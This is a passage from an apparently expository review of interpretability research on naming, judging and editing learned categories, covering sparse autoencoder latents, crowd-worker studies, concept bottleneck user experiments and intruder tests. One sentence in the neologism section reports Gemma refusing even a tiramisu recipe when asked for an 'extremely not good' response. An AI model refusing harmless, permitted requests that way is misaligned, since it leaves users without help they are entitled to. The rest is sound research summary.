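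*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the direction, but has a language model explain it. The method inserts the direction into the model's activations and trains the later layers to write an explanation. The trained model can then explain latents it has not seen before, including those from separately trained autoencoders, without anyone collecting examples for each one. The explanation is still a hypothesis to check against what the latent responds to and what it changes.

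### Revising a label

People can improve a label by testing it on examples that could prove it wrong. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and don't account for latents that respond to several unrelated things. They test labels on close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. If a latent labelled "drinks" responds only to coffee, a sentence about tea is a close negative.

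Ma and colleagues also write the label as several components instead of one phrase, so a label could list coffee and coffins separately. A search then refines the label step by step, exploring alternative revisions as branches of a tree. They report that both changes improved the explanations, and that the close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

Close negatives are best at catching labels that are too broad. The coffee label is too narrow, because it misses coffins, which also activate the latent. To find them, the search would have to include weaker or rarer activations, or try words with similar spellings.

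People can also construct test inputs instead of searching for them. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examine latents that seem to represent reasoning. They insert individual words into text to see whether the words alone activate a latent, and have a language model look for counterexamples to its label. If "therefore" activates a "reasoning" latent in a sentence that contains no reasoning, the latent may represent only the vocabulary typical of reasoning. They also argue on theoretical grounds that sparse training can favour such simple cues over the more varied behaviour that accompanies them. Someone who removed such a latent to stop a model from reasoning might only change how it words its answers.

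### When people do the grouping

Some researchers let people form the categories as well as name them. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to do this for a network that recognises 200 species of bird. The network's second-to-last layer had thousands of units, so the researchers first trained a small additional network to reproduce the original network's score for each species from five units. Accuracy on the twelve species they studied was practically unchanged.

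For each photograph, the researchers took the smallest set of units that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species, then highlighted the part of the image that activated each unit. This gave 1,502 highlighted regions in 691 photographs. The five people saw all the regions for one species together, without knowing which unit each came from. They sorted the regions into groups, named the groups (for example, "eye" or "open wing"), and left out any that made no sense to them.

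Participants left roughly 20–40% of the regions unnamed for most species. Some of these regions fell on the edge of the picture or on unclear background, and others were recognisable but too rare to form a group. Most explanations had at least one named region, but for most participants, fewer than half had every region named. Someone using these names to edit the network would have seen only part of the evidence behind many of its decisions.

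The five people largely agreed on which regions to leave unnamed. The most common outcome was that all five named a region, and the next most common was that none did. On average, any two people both named 79% of the regions that at least one of them had named.

To compare the groups themselves, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched one person's groups with another's so that as many regions as possible fell in matching groups. Each group could match only one other in the strict version, but several in the looser version. If one person puts twenty regions under "wing" and another puts twelve of them under "body" and eight under "open wing", the two people agree on twelve regions in the strict version and all twenty in the looser one.

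| Average over all pairs of people and species | One group matches one | One group can match several |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in matching groups | 78% | 91% |
| Of these, regions with equivalent names | 57% | 53% |
| Of these, regions with equivalent or overlapping names | 98% | 97% |

People agreed more on the groups than on what to call them. The high figures in the last row are less impressive than they look, because "wing" and "wing and eye" counted as overlapping. If two people each sorted regions into three groups at random, the best one-to-one pairing of their groups would still cover at least a third of the regions. The 78% agreement on groups is well above that, which suggests that people saw many of the same patterns.

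The groups did not correspond closely to units. On average, only about two thirds of the named regions in a group came from that group's most common unit, and only about half of the named regions from a unit belonged to that unit's most common group. A person who named a group "wing" could not remove wings by switching off a single unit, and switching off the group's most common unit would also remove other things. The groups help describe the network's decisions, but editing them would require the kind of splitting described earlier.

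The names can still point to a problem worth fixing. In one person's summary, "eye" was the only named reason for recognising 88% of the black-capped vireos. A birdwatcher could judge whether the eye is distinctive enough to identify the species or whether the network has learned a shortcut.

The follow-up study, *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi‐Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), used two image recognition tasks. Participants again sorted regions into groups, and the system counted how often each combination of groups explained a decision across the test images. A few groups were enough to explain the decisions, and participants agreed on the groups to a significant extent. The second task makes it less likely that the agreement in the first study was specific to birds, whose parts have familiar names.

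### Starting from the name

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a system in which a person first chooses a concept, such as "shadow", and then trains a detector for it. The system cuts images into patches and places similar ones close together. The user marks some patches as showing the concept and others as not showing it, and a small network learns to tell the two groups apart using the activations of the network under study. The small network gives each patch a confidence between 0 and 1, and the user corrects its mistakes. Its confident mistakes are especially useful, for the same reason that close negatives help to test a label.

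ConceptExtract is a tool for model developers, not lay users. A developer might use it to find out whether shadows prevent a driving system from recognising cargo that has fallen on the road. ConceptExtract measures how a concept, such as shadows, affects the model's predictions and how well the model does on images that contain it. Zhao and colleagues report that training on suitably altered images then consistently improved the models.

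The name is more likely to fit here because the user teaches the detector what it means. But "shadow" is then the detector's category. The driving system may have no single category for shadows, or may divide them among several that also respond to dark cars, so this kind of name does not identify something a person could switch off.

De Santis and colleagues tested names for categories that a model forms without labels. Their image classifier learns a limited set of concepts and uses them both to redraw the image and to predict its class. In one example, it recognised a dark-eyed junco from concepts for the eyes and beak, the wings, and a tree trunk. The researchers gave 72 participants 18 questions each. Participants answered some questions without words, by choosing the image that best represented a concept or finding the one that didn't belong. In others, they named a set of images.

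De Santis and colleagues conclude that their concepts are easier for people to interpret than those of earlier models. This could help people edit the model, because someone who recognises a concept as a tree trunk can ask whether it should count as evidence for a bird. But a name that fits a handful of images may not fit every image that activates the concept. The classifier also recalculates each concept's weight for every image, so people can't tell from even an accurate name how much the trunk will count in the next photograph.

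### When no word fits

Sometimes a category is consistent but people have no word for it. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that surprised top players and went on to win the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that the move may have come from a general pattern that people had not thought of. They also cite work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can sometimes understand a concept that has no name.

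Some researchers propose coining new words for learned concepts that only roughly match human ones. If a concept has a familiar name, people may assume it is the same as their own. Calling a unit that responds roughly to sentiment "sentiment-M", with M for machine, reminds them to look for differences. This might keep someone editing the network from hastily merging the category with another that merely sounds similar.

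Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can describe any new concept with existing words, but they argue for new words because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. For example, having the word "house" makes it much easier to talk about courthouses and houseboats. Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the objection that models' concepts will become more like ours as models improve. They expect the opposite for systems that exceed human ability, since such systems will know things that people don't.

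In their experiments, the new words are additions to a language model's vocabulary. The method adds a word w with a new embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), inserts w into many prompts, and pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Training then adjusts only the embedding E_w to minimise the average error in preferring the right response:

minimise over E_w: average of L(prompt, preferred, rejected).

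All the original weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt leaves out the new word.

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemma learned a word for giving a response the requested length. On the test instructions, the unmodified model never met the length requirement when asked in ordinary English. With the new word, many more responses met it. The second word was for making responses more varied. In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding it within ten. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied and it was much more likely to find the number.

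Both words convey a human concept to the model. Only the third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to humans. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and rated them, and the researchers trained a new word to distinguish its highest-rated responses from its lowest-rated ones. Using this word to ask for "extremely good" responses gave an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. They noticed that the second request could produce a refusal, even for a tiramisu recipe, and that refusals were often among the responses Gemma rated lowest.

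The result is modest, since the difference is 0.6 points and the researchers chose in advance which contrast the word should capture. The word stands for a pattern in the model's responses, and the experiment doesn't link it to any unit or latent that a person could edit. People still have to use the word to find out what it means.

One way to find out what a new word means is to ask the model to define it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using words they had trained for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Automatic labels are scored similarly, but on how well they predict an activation rather than whether they reproduce a behaviour.

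A definition can pass this test and still be useless to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a word that the earlier researchers had trained to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack answer" did make its answers much shorter. But someone who saw "lack" in a list of categories would be unlikely to guess that it controlled length. They would do better to read a few answers and rename it "one sentence".

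## How well people without training can judge and edit categories

How well someone edits a learned category depends on four things, which researchers can measure separately: whether the person can see what the category contains, whether they can judge if it should influence the output, whether other people would make the same decision, and whether the edited model does better on new data.

People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Participants who split prototypes of pets usually preferred the result, although they agreed on only half of the labels. In the classifier of abusive messages, removing the detectors that crowd workers rejected widened both gender gaps.

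### Seeing what a category contains

People find a network easier to understand when each decision depends on few categories. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports a test of this with workers on Mechanical Turk. The image network originally computed each class's score from 2,048 units. The researchers kept those units but retrained the final layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so that each score depended on only about 39 units.

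The workers saw five of the units that the network uses for one class, but not the class's name. Each unit appeared as an artificial image that strongly activates it, along with the unit's weight. The workers then chose which of three photographs best fitted the five patterns. The correct answer was the photograph that the network gave the highest probability for that class. Five workers did each task, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the answer.

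Over about 1,000 tasks, the workers were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse version and 35.6% for the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They beat chance on the sparse version even when the correct photograph showed an object from a different class (57.3%), so they were following the network and not just recognising the object. Both versions use the same units, so the poor result for the ordinary one doesn't mean that its units are unreadable. The ordinary version spreads each decision across 2,048 units, so any five of them explain little of it.

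Another experiment concerned the network's mistakes. In over 30% of the sparse version's errors, setting a single unit to zero corrected the prediction. Wong and colleagues showed workers the misclassified photographs with two patterns, again without names, one from the top unit for the wrong class and one from the top unit for the right class. Workers found the wrong class's pattern in 70.7% of the photographs. When the researchers replaced it with a random unit's pattern, workers found that pattern in only 16.6%. This rules out that workers simply see any pattern they are shown, which few other studies of this kind can do.

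People can also describe parts of individual images and leave the search for patterns to a program. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents a system called SECA that works this way. A standard technique highlights the parts of each photograph that matter most to the network, and crowd workers label them with descriptions such as "cross sign" or "flash light". The program turns the descriptions into a table of images and concepts, then looks for combinations of concepts that go with a predicted class. An auditor can use it to check whether the network recognises ambulances by a cross together with a flashing light, or by the blue sky behind them. The workers don't have to notice what hundreds of pictures have in common or decide whether sky is a legitimate cue.

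### Judging whether it should matter

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked a crowd something closer to that last question. They worked with 232 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network had learned from images altered to fool it, a kind of training that tends to make units easier for people to read. For each class, they selected the five units with the highest importance, defined as

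importance = average activation on images assigned to the class × weight towards the class.

For each of the resulting 1,160 pairs of class and unit, workers saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and versions that exaggerated the pattern the unit responded to. They also saw a definition of the class and some ordinary examples. They decided whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair. In 160 pairs, spread over 93 classes, the majority placed the pattern outside the main object. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they did so for all five of the class's patterns.

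Five photographs are a small basis for judging a whole category, so Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs in each class with the highest activations, about 5% of the class. They showed new groups of workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 patterns, the majority said that the highlighted regions showed the same thing in both sets. This is good evidence that people can interpret the patterns when activations are fairly strong, but it doesn't cover the other 95% of the photographs.

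The researchers also tested whether other networks depend on the patterns that workers had judged to be outside the object. They added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the loss of accuracy. One standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) in 95.4% of the test photographs. Noise on any of the outside patterns, such as the water, lowered that figure by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the duck lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over all classes, noise outside the object lowered accuracy about as much as noise on it in each of the four networks tested, so the workers had identified cues that networks use.

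It is harder to determine whether a network should use those cues. The workers judged where a cue was located, and that doesn't always show which edit is right. Water isn't part of a duck, but it is a useful cue for ducks as long as new photographs come from the same kind of source. The school bus's wheels are a poor cue, even though a worker would correctly place them on the bus.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and 5,000 pairs. Annotators placed the pattern outside the object in 630 pairs, across 357 classes, and a check like the earlier one confirmed 95.3% of the pairs. Whether a pattern is part of the object also depends on the class. One unit responds to flowers, which are part of a daisy but not of a monarch butterfly. Removing that unit for every class because of the butterflies would damage the recognition of daisies,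 which is another reason to prune by class.

Wang and colleagues then used these judgements to rank the photographs within each class. A photograph's rank depends on how strongly it shows the patterns that annotators placed outside the object:

spuriosity(x) = average over these patterns of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on photograph x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. A photograph of an otter in rippling water ranks higher than one of an otter on land. All 89 networks tested were less accurate on low-ranked photographs. Retraining only the final layer on low-ranked photographs reduced this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

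This comes close to showing that non-experts' judgements can improve a model. The gap alone is weak evidence, because a network presumably also does worse on photographs where a legitimate part, such as the otter's head, is hard to see. The retraining result is stronger evidence, but the annotators only said where each pattern was. The researchers decided what to do about it, and the method changed the network's weights without anyone choosing a category to remove.

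In some classes, networks did worse when the outside pattern was present. Wang and colleagues attribute this to patterns that are even more typical of another class. Nobody could predict the drop in performance from example photographs of one class alone.

### Telling apart patterns that occur together

Photographs of one class usually have several things in common, so workers may name the wrong one, as with the prototype that might respond to yellow or to squares. Wong and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing, for each version of their network, 1,000 pairs of classes that share a unit. Five workers saw three photographs from each class in a pair, all of which strongly activated the unit. They said whether the six photographs shared a pattern, described the pattern in their own words, and decided for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings.

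Workers could identify the shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse version than for the ordinary one. Their descriptions also helped to predict what the network would do. They described one pattern as a chain-link fence and considered it part of the surroundings of the class "ballplayer". When the researchers pasted such a fence into photographs of other things, the sparse version classified them as ballplayers. Adding water similarly led it to classify photographs as snorkels. These examples test both what activates the unit and how the network uses it, which a judgement about location alone doesn't do.

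### What the workers could not judge

Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as gender or race. If a network relies on a person's apparent gender, the highlighted region may be the whole face. A worker can then correctly say that the face is part of the person without learning that the network relies on apparent gender.

Comparing very different examples may help people judge what a network has learned. In a network that sorts portraits by hair colour, Wang and colleagues found units that responded to faces instead of hair. The people in the photographs that activated these units most appeared to share one race, and those in the photographs that activated them least appeared to share another. The researchers concluded that the network might associate brown skin with brown hair, which the highlighted regions alone would not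 have revealed. They drew this conclusion themselves, so it is uncertain whether untrained workers would have noticed the pattern.

Examples also don't show whether a category counts for or against a class. Wong and colleagues examined a text classifier whose developers had tried to stop it from treating mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for categories that counted against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to comments that the classifier had correctly labelled toxic changed the label 74.4% of the time. Someone who saw only the word clouds would recognise the identity words but would need the weights to see that the developers had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

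Limiting the number of categories people review keeps the task manageable but leaves the rest unexamined. The workers in *Salient ImageNet* saw only the five most important units for each class, and they judged more patterns to be outside the object for the fourth and fifth units than for the first three. Units ranked below the fifth may well include an even larger share of irrelevant cues.

### Five workers and one editor

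The crowd studies mostly report majority decisions, while an editing tool usually has one user. If each worker judges correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. Using the group's result to estimate a single editor's accuracy would then give a figure that is considerably too high.

A vote among workers doesn't correct mistakes that have a common cause. If all five photographs of a duck contain both water and reeds, every worker may choose the label "water" even though the unit responds to reeds. High agreement would then mean that the pictures had misled everyone in the same way.

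How much users agree depends on what they are grouping. In the splitting study, for example, agreement differed between birds and pets. People who form similar groups may still name them differently. These differences are acceptable in a personal tool, because each user may want a different division. But when many people use the same model, one person's edit changes the output for everyone, so somebody has to decide whose categories to adopt.

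### Correcting values on single inputs

The largest experiments on practical benefit concern value correction, which doesn't change the categories themselves. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited participants through Prolific for two studies. They excluded people who failed attention checks or kept leaving the page, which left 363 participants who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 who distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows.

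Each participant classified ten items and received no feedback. The model was a concept bottleneck with six named concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers selected the items so that it was right on eight and wrong on two. One group worked without the model, a second saw only its answer, and a third also saw which concepts it had detected. The fourth group could switch the concepts on and off and see how the model's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

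| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that participants could change | 83 | 83 |
| The model on its own | 80 | 80 |

For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly (by more than chance would easily explain), with no significant difference between them. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw just the answer. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 80% with either kind of material, and participants who could change the concepts beat that by only three percentage points.

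With the sparrows, most of the benefit came from accepting correct advice. When the model classified a bird correctly, participants were right 89% of the time with changeable concepts, compared with 74% without support. When the model was wrong, participants with changeable concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall figures imply roughly 70% for participants without support, but the difference was not significant. For emails that the model got wrong, fixed concepts did help, with participants right 68% of the time, compared with 55% when they saw only the model's answer.

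Participants could often tell which concepts were wrong. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the values the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For the emails, whose concepts are more open to interpretation, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of the participants in each study never changed anything. The others changed about half of the wrong values for sparrows and a third for emails.

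A low rate of changes to correct values can still matter, because correct values are usually more numerous. Suppose that 6 of the 60 values a participant sees are wrong. At the rates for sparrows, the participant would change two of these, along with nearly three of the 54 correct ones. (Some of those changes may have been experiments to see how the model would respond.)

Among participants who changed at least one value, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. But this compares only those who chose to engage in one group with everyone in the other, including the less motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because excluding participants who never changed a value didn't improve the results for emails. That is reasonable, though motivation may matter more in an unfamiliar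 task. The researchers had also selected sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, which is often not the case in practice.

### When correct concepts do not improve the answer

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. The researchers divided them into eight groups, which differed in the model's accuracy and in whether participants could see its concepts, change them, and view highlighted regions.

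Participants who saw the concepts played more accurately than those who saw only the recommended move, with a p-value of 0.042. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The test counted only improvements. Counting differences in both directions would have doubled the p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants who changed concept values did not play significantly better, but they agreed with the model more often, on 86.7% of moves compared with 77.1%. Being able to adjust a model may therefore increase people's trust in it without improving their decisions.

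Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups of 13 and the use of sliders for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. Of the 52 participants who could change a value, only 23 did, which makes a benefit harder to detect.

The other study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or as seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model based its advice on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of these photographs. The participants were right on 78.3%. Those who changed concept values scored 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the others. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. It also had no group without the model, so it can't show whether the model's advice helped.

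Furby and colleagues found that the doctors' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate but didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis at all. The doctors could correct a concept's value, such as whether a growth was scaly, but not the weight the model gave it, even if they would have weighted it differently. The model therefore couldn't use their knowledge of what scaliness means for a diagnosis.

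Studies of value correction are weaker evidence about how well people edit categories. To correct a value, a person only has to see whether one sparrow has a striped chest, but to edit the category they have to know what activates it across thousands of photographs and whether it should count towards either species. Someone who changes a value also sees the effect on the case in front of them and can reverse it at once, while an edit to a category affects inputs they may never see. These studies also measured the person's answers, which can improve without any change to the model. They did find that many people overlook errors in a short list of named concepts, and there is little reason to expect people to do better with hundreds of unnamed ones.

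### Latents in a language model

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a system for finding and testing the latents of a language model. The user types a concept such as "plant", and the system shows which layers have the most latents with matching labels. The user then chooses a layer and sees its latents on a map, arranged by how similar their labels are. For each latent, the system shows example texts and the words that the latent makes more or less likely. Users can enter their own sentences to see where the latent is active, then steer the model to see how the output changes.

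One display compares how strongly each example activates the latent with how similar it is to the label. In a demonstration, an expert examined a latent labelled as referring to plants and noticed an example that activated it strongly but was not very similar to the label. The example used "plant" to mean a factory. This is the same kind of mistake as with coffee and coffins, and the display made it easy to find without reading all the examples.

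Twelve students then tried the system. They first looked for the latent most relevant to negative emotions and then explored a topic of their choice. They gave the system's components average ratings between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. But these ratings measure satisfaction, and the study didn't compare the system with another tool or score whether students chose the right latent. All 12 studied computer science, had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. Li and colleagues acknowledge that beginners might have difficulties that the study didn't reveal. One participant said that choosing a layer well requires some understanding of how layers differ.

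The students also left the latents as they found them, since nobody had to merge, split or permanently remove anything.

### Knowledge of the subject and of machine learning

The table compares the main user studies, including those described in earlier sections. The last column gives the most useful comparison for judging each result.

| Study | Participants | Task | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
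| Michalski and colleagues | 54 people from Prolific | Split prototypes | Preference, agreement | Original prototype |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Crowd workers, ten per question | Match word clouds to classes | F1, gender gaps | Removal of better-rated detectors |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers | Remove named concepts | Accuracy | Random removal |
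| *A Graphical Framework* | 22 people without a particular background, plus experts | Replace visual parts | Accuracy | Experts' choices |
| Xiong and colleagues | 30 paid non-experts | Rate concepts chosen by a system | Ratings | None |
| Wei and colleagues | An archaeologist, a deep-learning researcher, six students | Move images on a map | Accuracy | Retraining without edits |
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues | Five people | Group and name image regions | Agreement | Other participants |
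| De Santis and colleagues | 72 people | Recognise and name concepts | Answers to 18 questions | Earlier models |
| Singla and Feizi | Crowd workers, five per question | Place patterns in or outside an object | Majority judgement | Weaker examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators | The same, for 1,000 classes | Judgements, accuracy gaps | Photographs without the pattern |
| Wong and colleagues | Crowd workers, five per question | Predict choices, find patterns | Correct answers | Ordinary final layer, random units |
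| Furby and colleagues, Blackjack | 104 people, mostly university staff and students | Correct values | Accuracy, agreement with the model | Recommended move only |
| Furby and colleagues, dermatology | 12 doctors and trainees | Correct values | Accuracy, agreement with the model | Participants who changed nothing |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 people from Prolific | Correct values | Accuracy | No support, answer only, fixed concepts |
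| Li and colleagues | 12 computer science students | Find and test latents | Ratings of the system | None |

None of these studies had lay people edit the latents of a language model. The best-controlled evidence that edits improve a model comes from the study that compared them with random removal, and its participants worked in machine learning. The evidence from non-experts is mostly about what they see in a category.

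Lack of training in machine learning seems to matter little when the categories are pictures of familiar things. When people replaced the visual parts that a network used for vehicles, those without a background in the field achieved most of the gain that experts did. Both groups presumably knew what vehicles such as school buses look like. The gap between novices and experts might be much larger for the latents of a language model, where the user also has to choose a layer and interpret a list of the words a latent promotes.

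Editing a model can also require knowledge of the subject. Participants who had never heard of Le Conte's sparrow could see whether a bird had a striped chest, and the model then used that to predict the species. Someone editing the model would have to decide whether a striped chest is a good reason to choose one species over another. A birdwatcher could answer that, but a machine learning engineer might have to look it up.

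Subject knowledge is not enough if the tool gives people no way to apply it, as the dermatologists' corrections show, or if the tool is hard to use, as the archaeologist found. To separate the effects of subject knowledge and technical knowledge, researchers could ask birdwatchers without technical training and engineers who know nothing about birds to edit the same bird prototypes. They would then need to compare the edited models on new photographs, with random edits as a control.

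## Features that people cannot read

In most of the studies so far, people judged either pictures of familiar things or names that someone else had chosen. Many latents have no such pictures or names, and their examples can look random even to a researcher. Someone who wants to edit such a latent needs to know why it makes no sense, because a better explanation would help only in some cases.

### The intruder test

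People can read a feature without having a word for it, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) presents a test for latents that uses only examples. A person sees five short passages. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The person has to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Unlike the label scoring described earlier, this test uses no labels, so a bad label can't lower the score.

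The researchers highlighted the words or word fragments that activate the latent, and a similar number chosen at random in the intruder. They divided each latent's activating passages into ten groups by activation strength and drew the four activating passages in each test from the same group. The test therefore covers weak activations, which a list of top examples leaves out.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the latents in a similar order (correlation 0.85) but were mostly lower. A small version of Llama 3.1 was right only 27% of the time, so almost every latent looks unreadable if the judge is weak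 enough.

Lay people would probably score lower than researchers who know what kinds of pattern to expect. The scores for individual latents are also imprecise, because the researchers attempted most latents only 10 to 20 times. With ten attempts per latent, someone who guessed every time would still score 40% or more on about one latent in eight.

Passing the test doesn't show that a person knows where a category ends. If four passages for the "coff" latent mentioned coffee and the intruder was about football, a person could easily pass without learning that the latent also activates on coffins. A latent's meaning can also vary with how strongly it activates. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so more weakly or more strongly than the rest. This intruder would be hard to find if the latent represented a single yes-or-no property, but a larger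 version of Llama 3.1 found the weakest example among the strongest ones 51% of the time.

A latent can seem unreadable for at least five reasons:

1. The latent is coherent, but its explanation is bad.
2. The boundary between two latents is arbitrary.
3. The pattern is real, but it has no name or only an expert would recognise it.
4. The meaning lies in a group of latents and not in any single one.
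5. The latent is an accident of one training run.

### Bad explanations and arbitrary boundaries

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people tell bad explanations from bad latents. Three language models each explain a latent, and the user compares their explanations with passages that activate it at various strengths.

Suppose a latent responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". These words have no topic in common, so a language model that looks for topics may write a vague or wrong explanation. A person soon notices that all three are misspelt, and the latent only needs a new label. Explanations can also miss a topic or tone shared by the passages that activate a latent.

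An arbitrary boundary, by contrast, is hard to notice in a single latent. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, one latent responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Both explanations were accurate, and both latents would presumably pass the intruder test. But an expert comparing their examples saw that the broader latent covered every word with the prefix except "state", much as in absorption. Users of DECODE therefore compare pairs of latents with similar directions before they judge explanations.

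Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability used the system to sort the 16,384 latents of one autoencoder. Each gave a final diagnosis to about a hundred latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The table lists the researchers' counts in the same order throughout.

| Diagnosis | By hand | After automatic labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary boundary | 26; 16; 14 | 57; 18; 42 |
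| Well explained | 41; 40; 61 | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
| Explanation misses a surface pattern | 3; 6; 4 | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Explanation misses the context | 2; 3; 2 | 731; 243; 590 |
| No visible pattern | 16; 20; 25 | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |

Neither column shows how common unreadable latents are. The system picks ambiguous latents for people to label, so the hand-labelled ones are not a fair sample. The automatic labels are unreliable. Their average F1 over the five diagnoses was only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' labels, when measured against a reference set that one of the system's developers made with help from a language model. The number of missed surface patterns also differs by a factor of 17 between two of the experts.

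Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder rather than the explanations. But the experts reported only that they saw no pattern in the 20 passages available for each latent. They would also see no pattern in a latent that requires expertise to recognize or that makes sense only as part of a group. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings, and latents best described by their effect on the output, may need a separate diagnosis.

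The study is more convincing about the limits of automatic scores. A rule that used only these scores recognised just 10% of the reference-set latents that had no visible pattern, and it classified 58% of them as well explained.

### Patterns that need an expert

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studies a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so each example was a row of 33 letters with some of them highlighted. One latent responded to the amino acid histidine (H) in a three-letter sequence found in enzymes called kinases. It detected nine of the 23 such sequences in the data and ignored all the other histidines in the same proteins. A lay person might notice that the highlighted letter is always H, but would be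 unlikely to guess why the latent responds to only some Hs.

The researchers ran the intruder test on 141 latents that were active fairly rarely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and no human participants. Seventeen latents passed, meaning that the judge found the intruder at least half of the time. If the test had only required accuracy significantly better than guessing, 61 would have passed.

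The judge also seems to have relied mostly on which letters were highlighted. A simple rule that compared only those letters was right in 36.3% of the trials, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%, and it passed 16 of the 17 latents that the judge passed. When the intruder's most common highlighted letter matched that of the other examples, the judge did no better than guessing. One latent for zinc-binding sites failed the test with a score of 42%, although a comparison with biologists' annotations confirmed that it responds to them. The 17 passes therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the latents a biochemist could read.

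Small details of the test can change the scores greatly. On latents known to respond to a single amino acid, the judge scored 17% when it could write only 16 tokens (words or word fragments) and 97% when it could write 512. The positions of the highlights can also reveal the intruder. Real examples always had a highlight in the centre, so if the intruder's highlights were placed at random, a program given only their positions could find it 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by copying the intruder's highlights from a real example. Paulo and Belrose placed theirs at random, so a similar cue may have raised their scores.

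### Meaning spread over several latents

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction, but the activations for some features lie along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, instead of a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that Llama 3.1's activations for the days of the week form a ring. When they moved the activations gradually from the centre of the Wednesday examples to the centre of the Thursday ones, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

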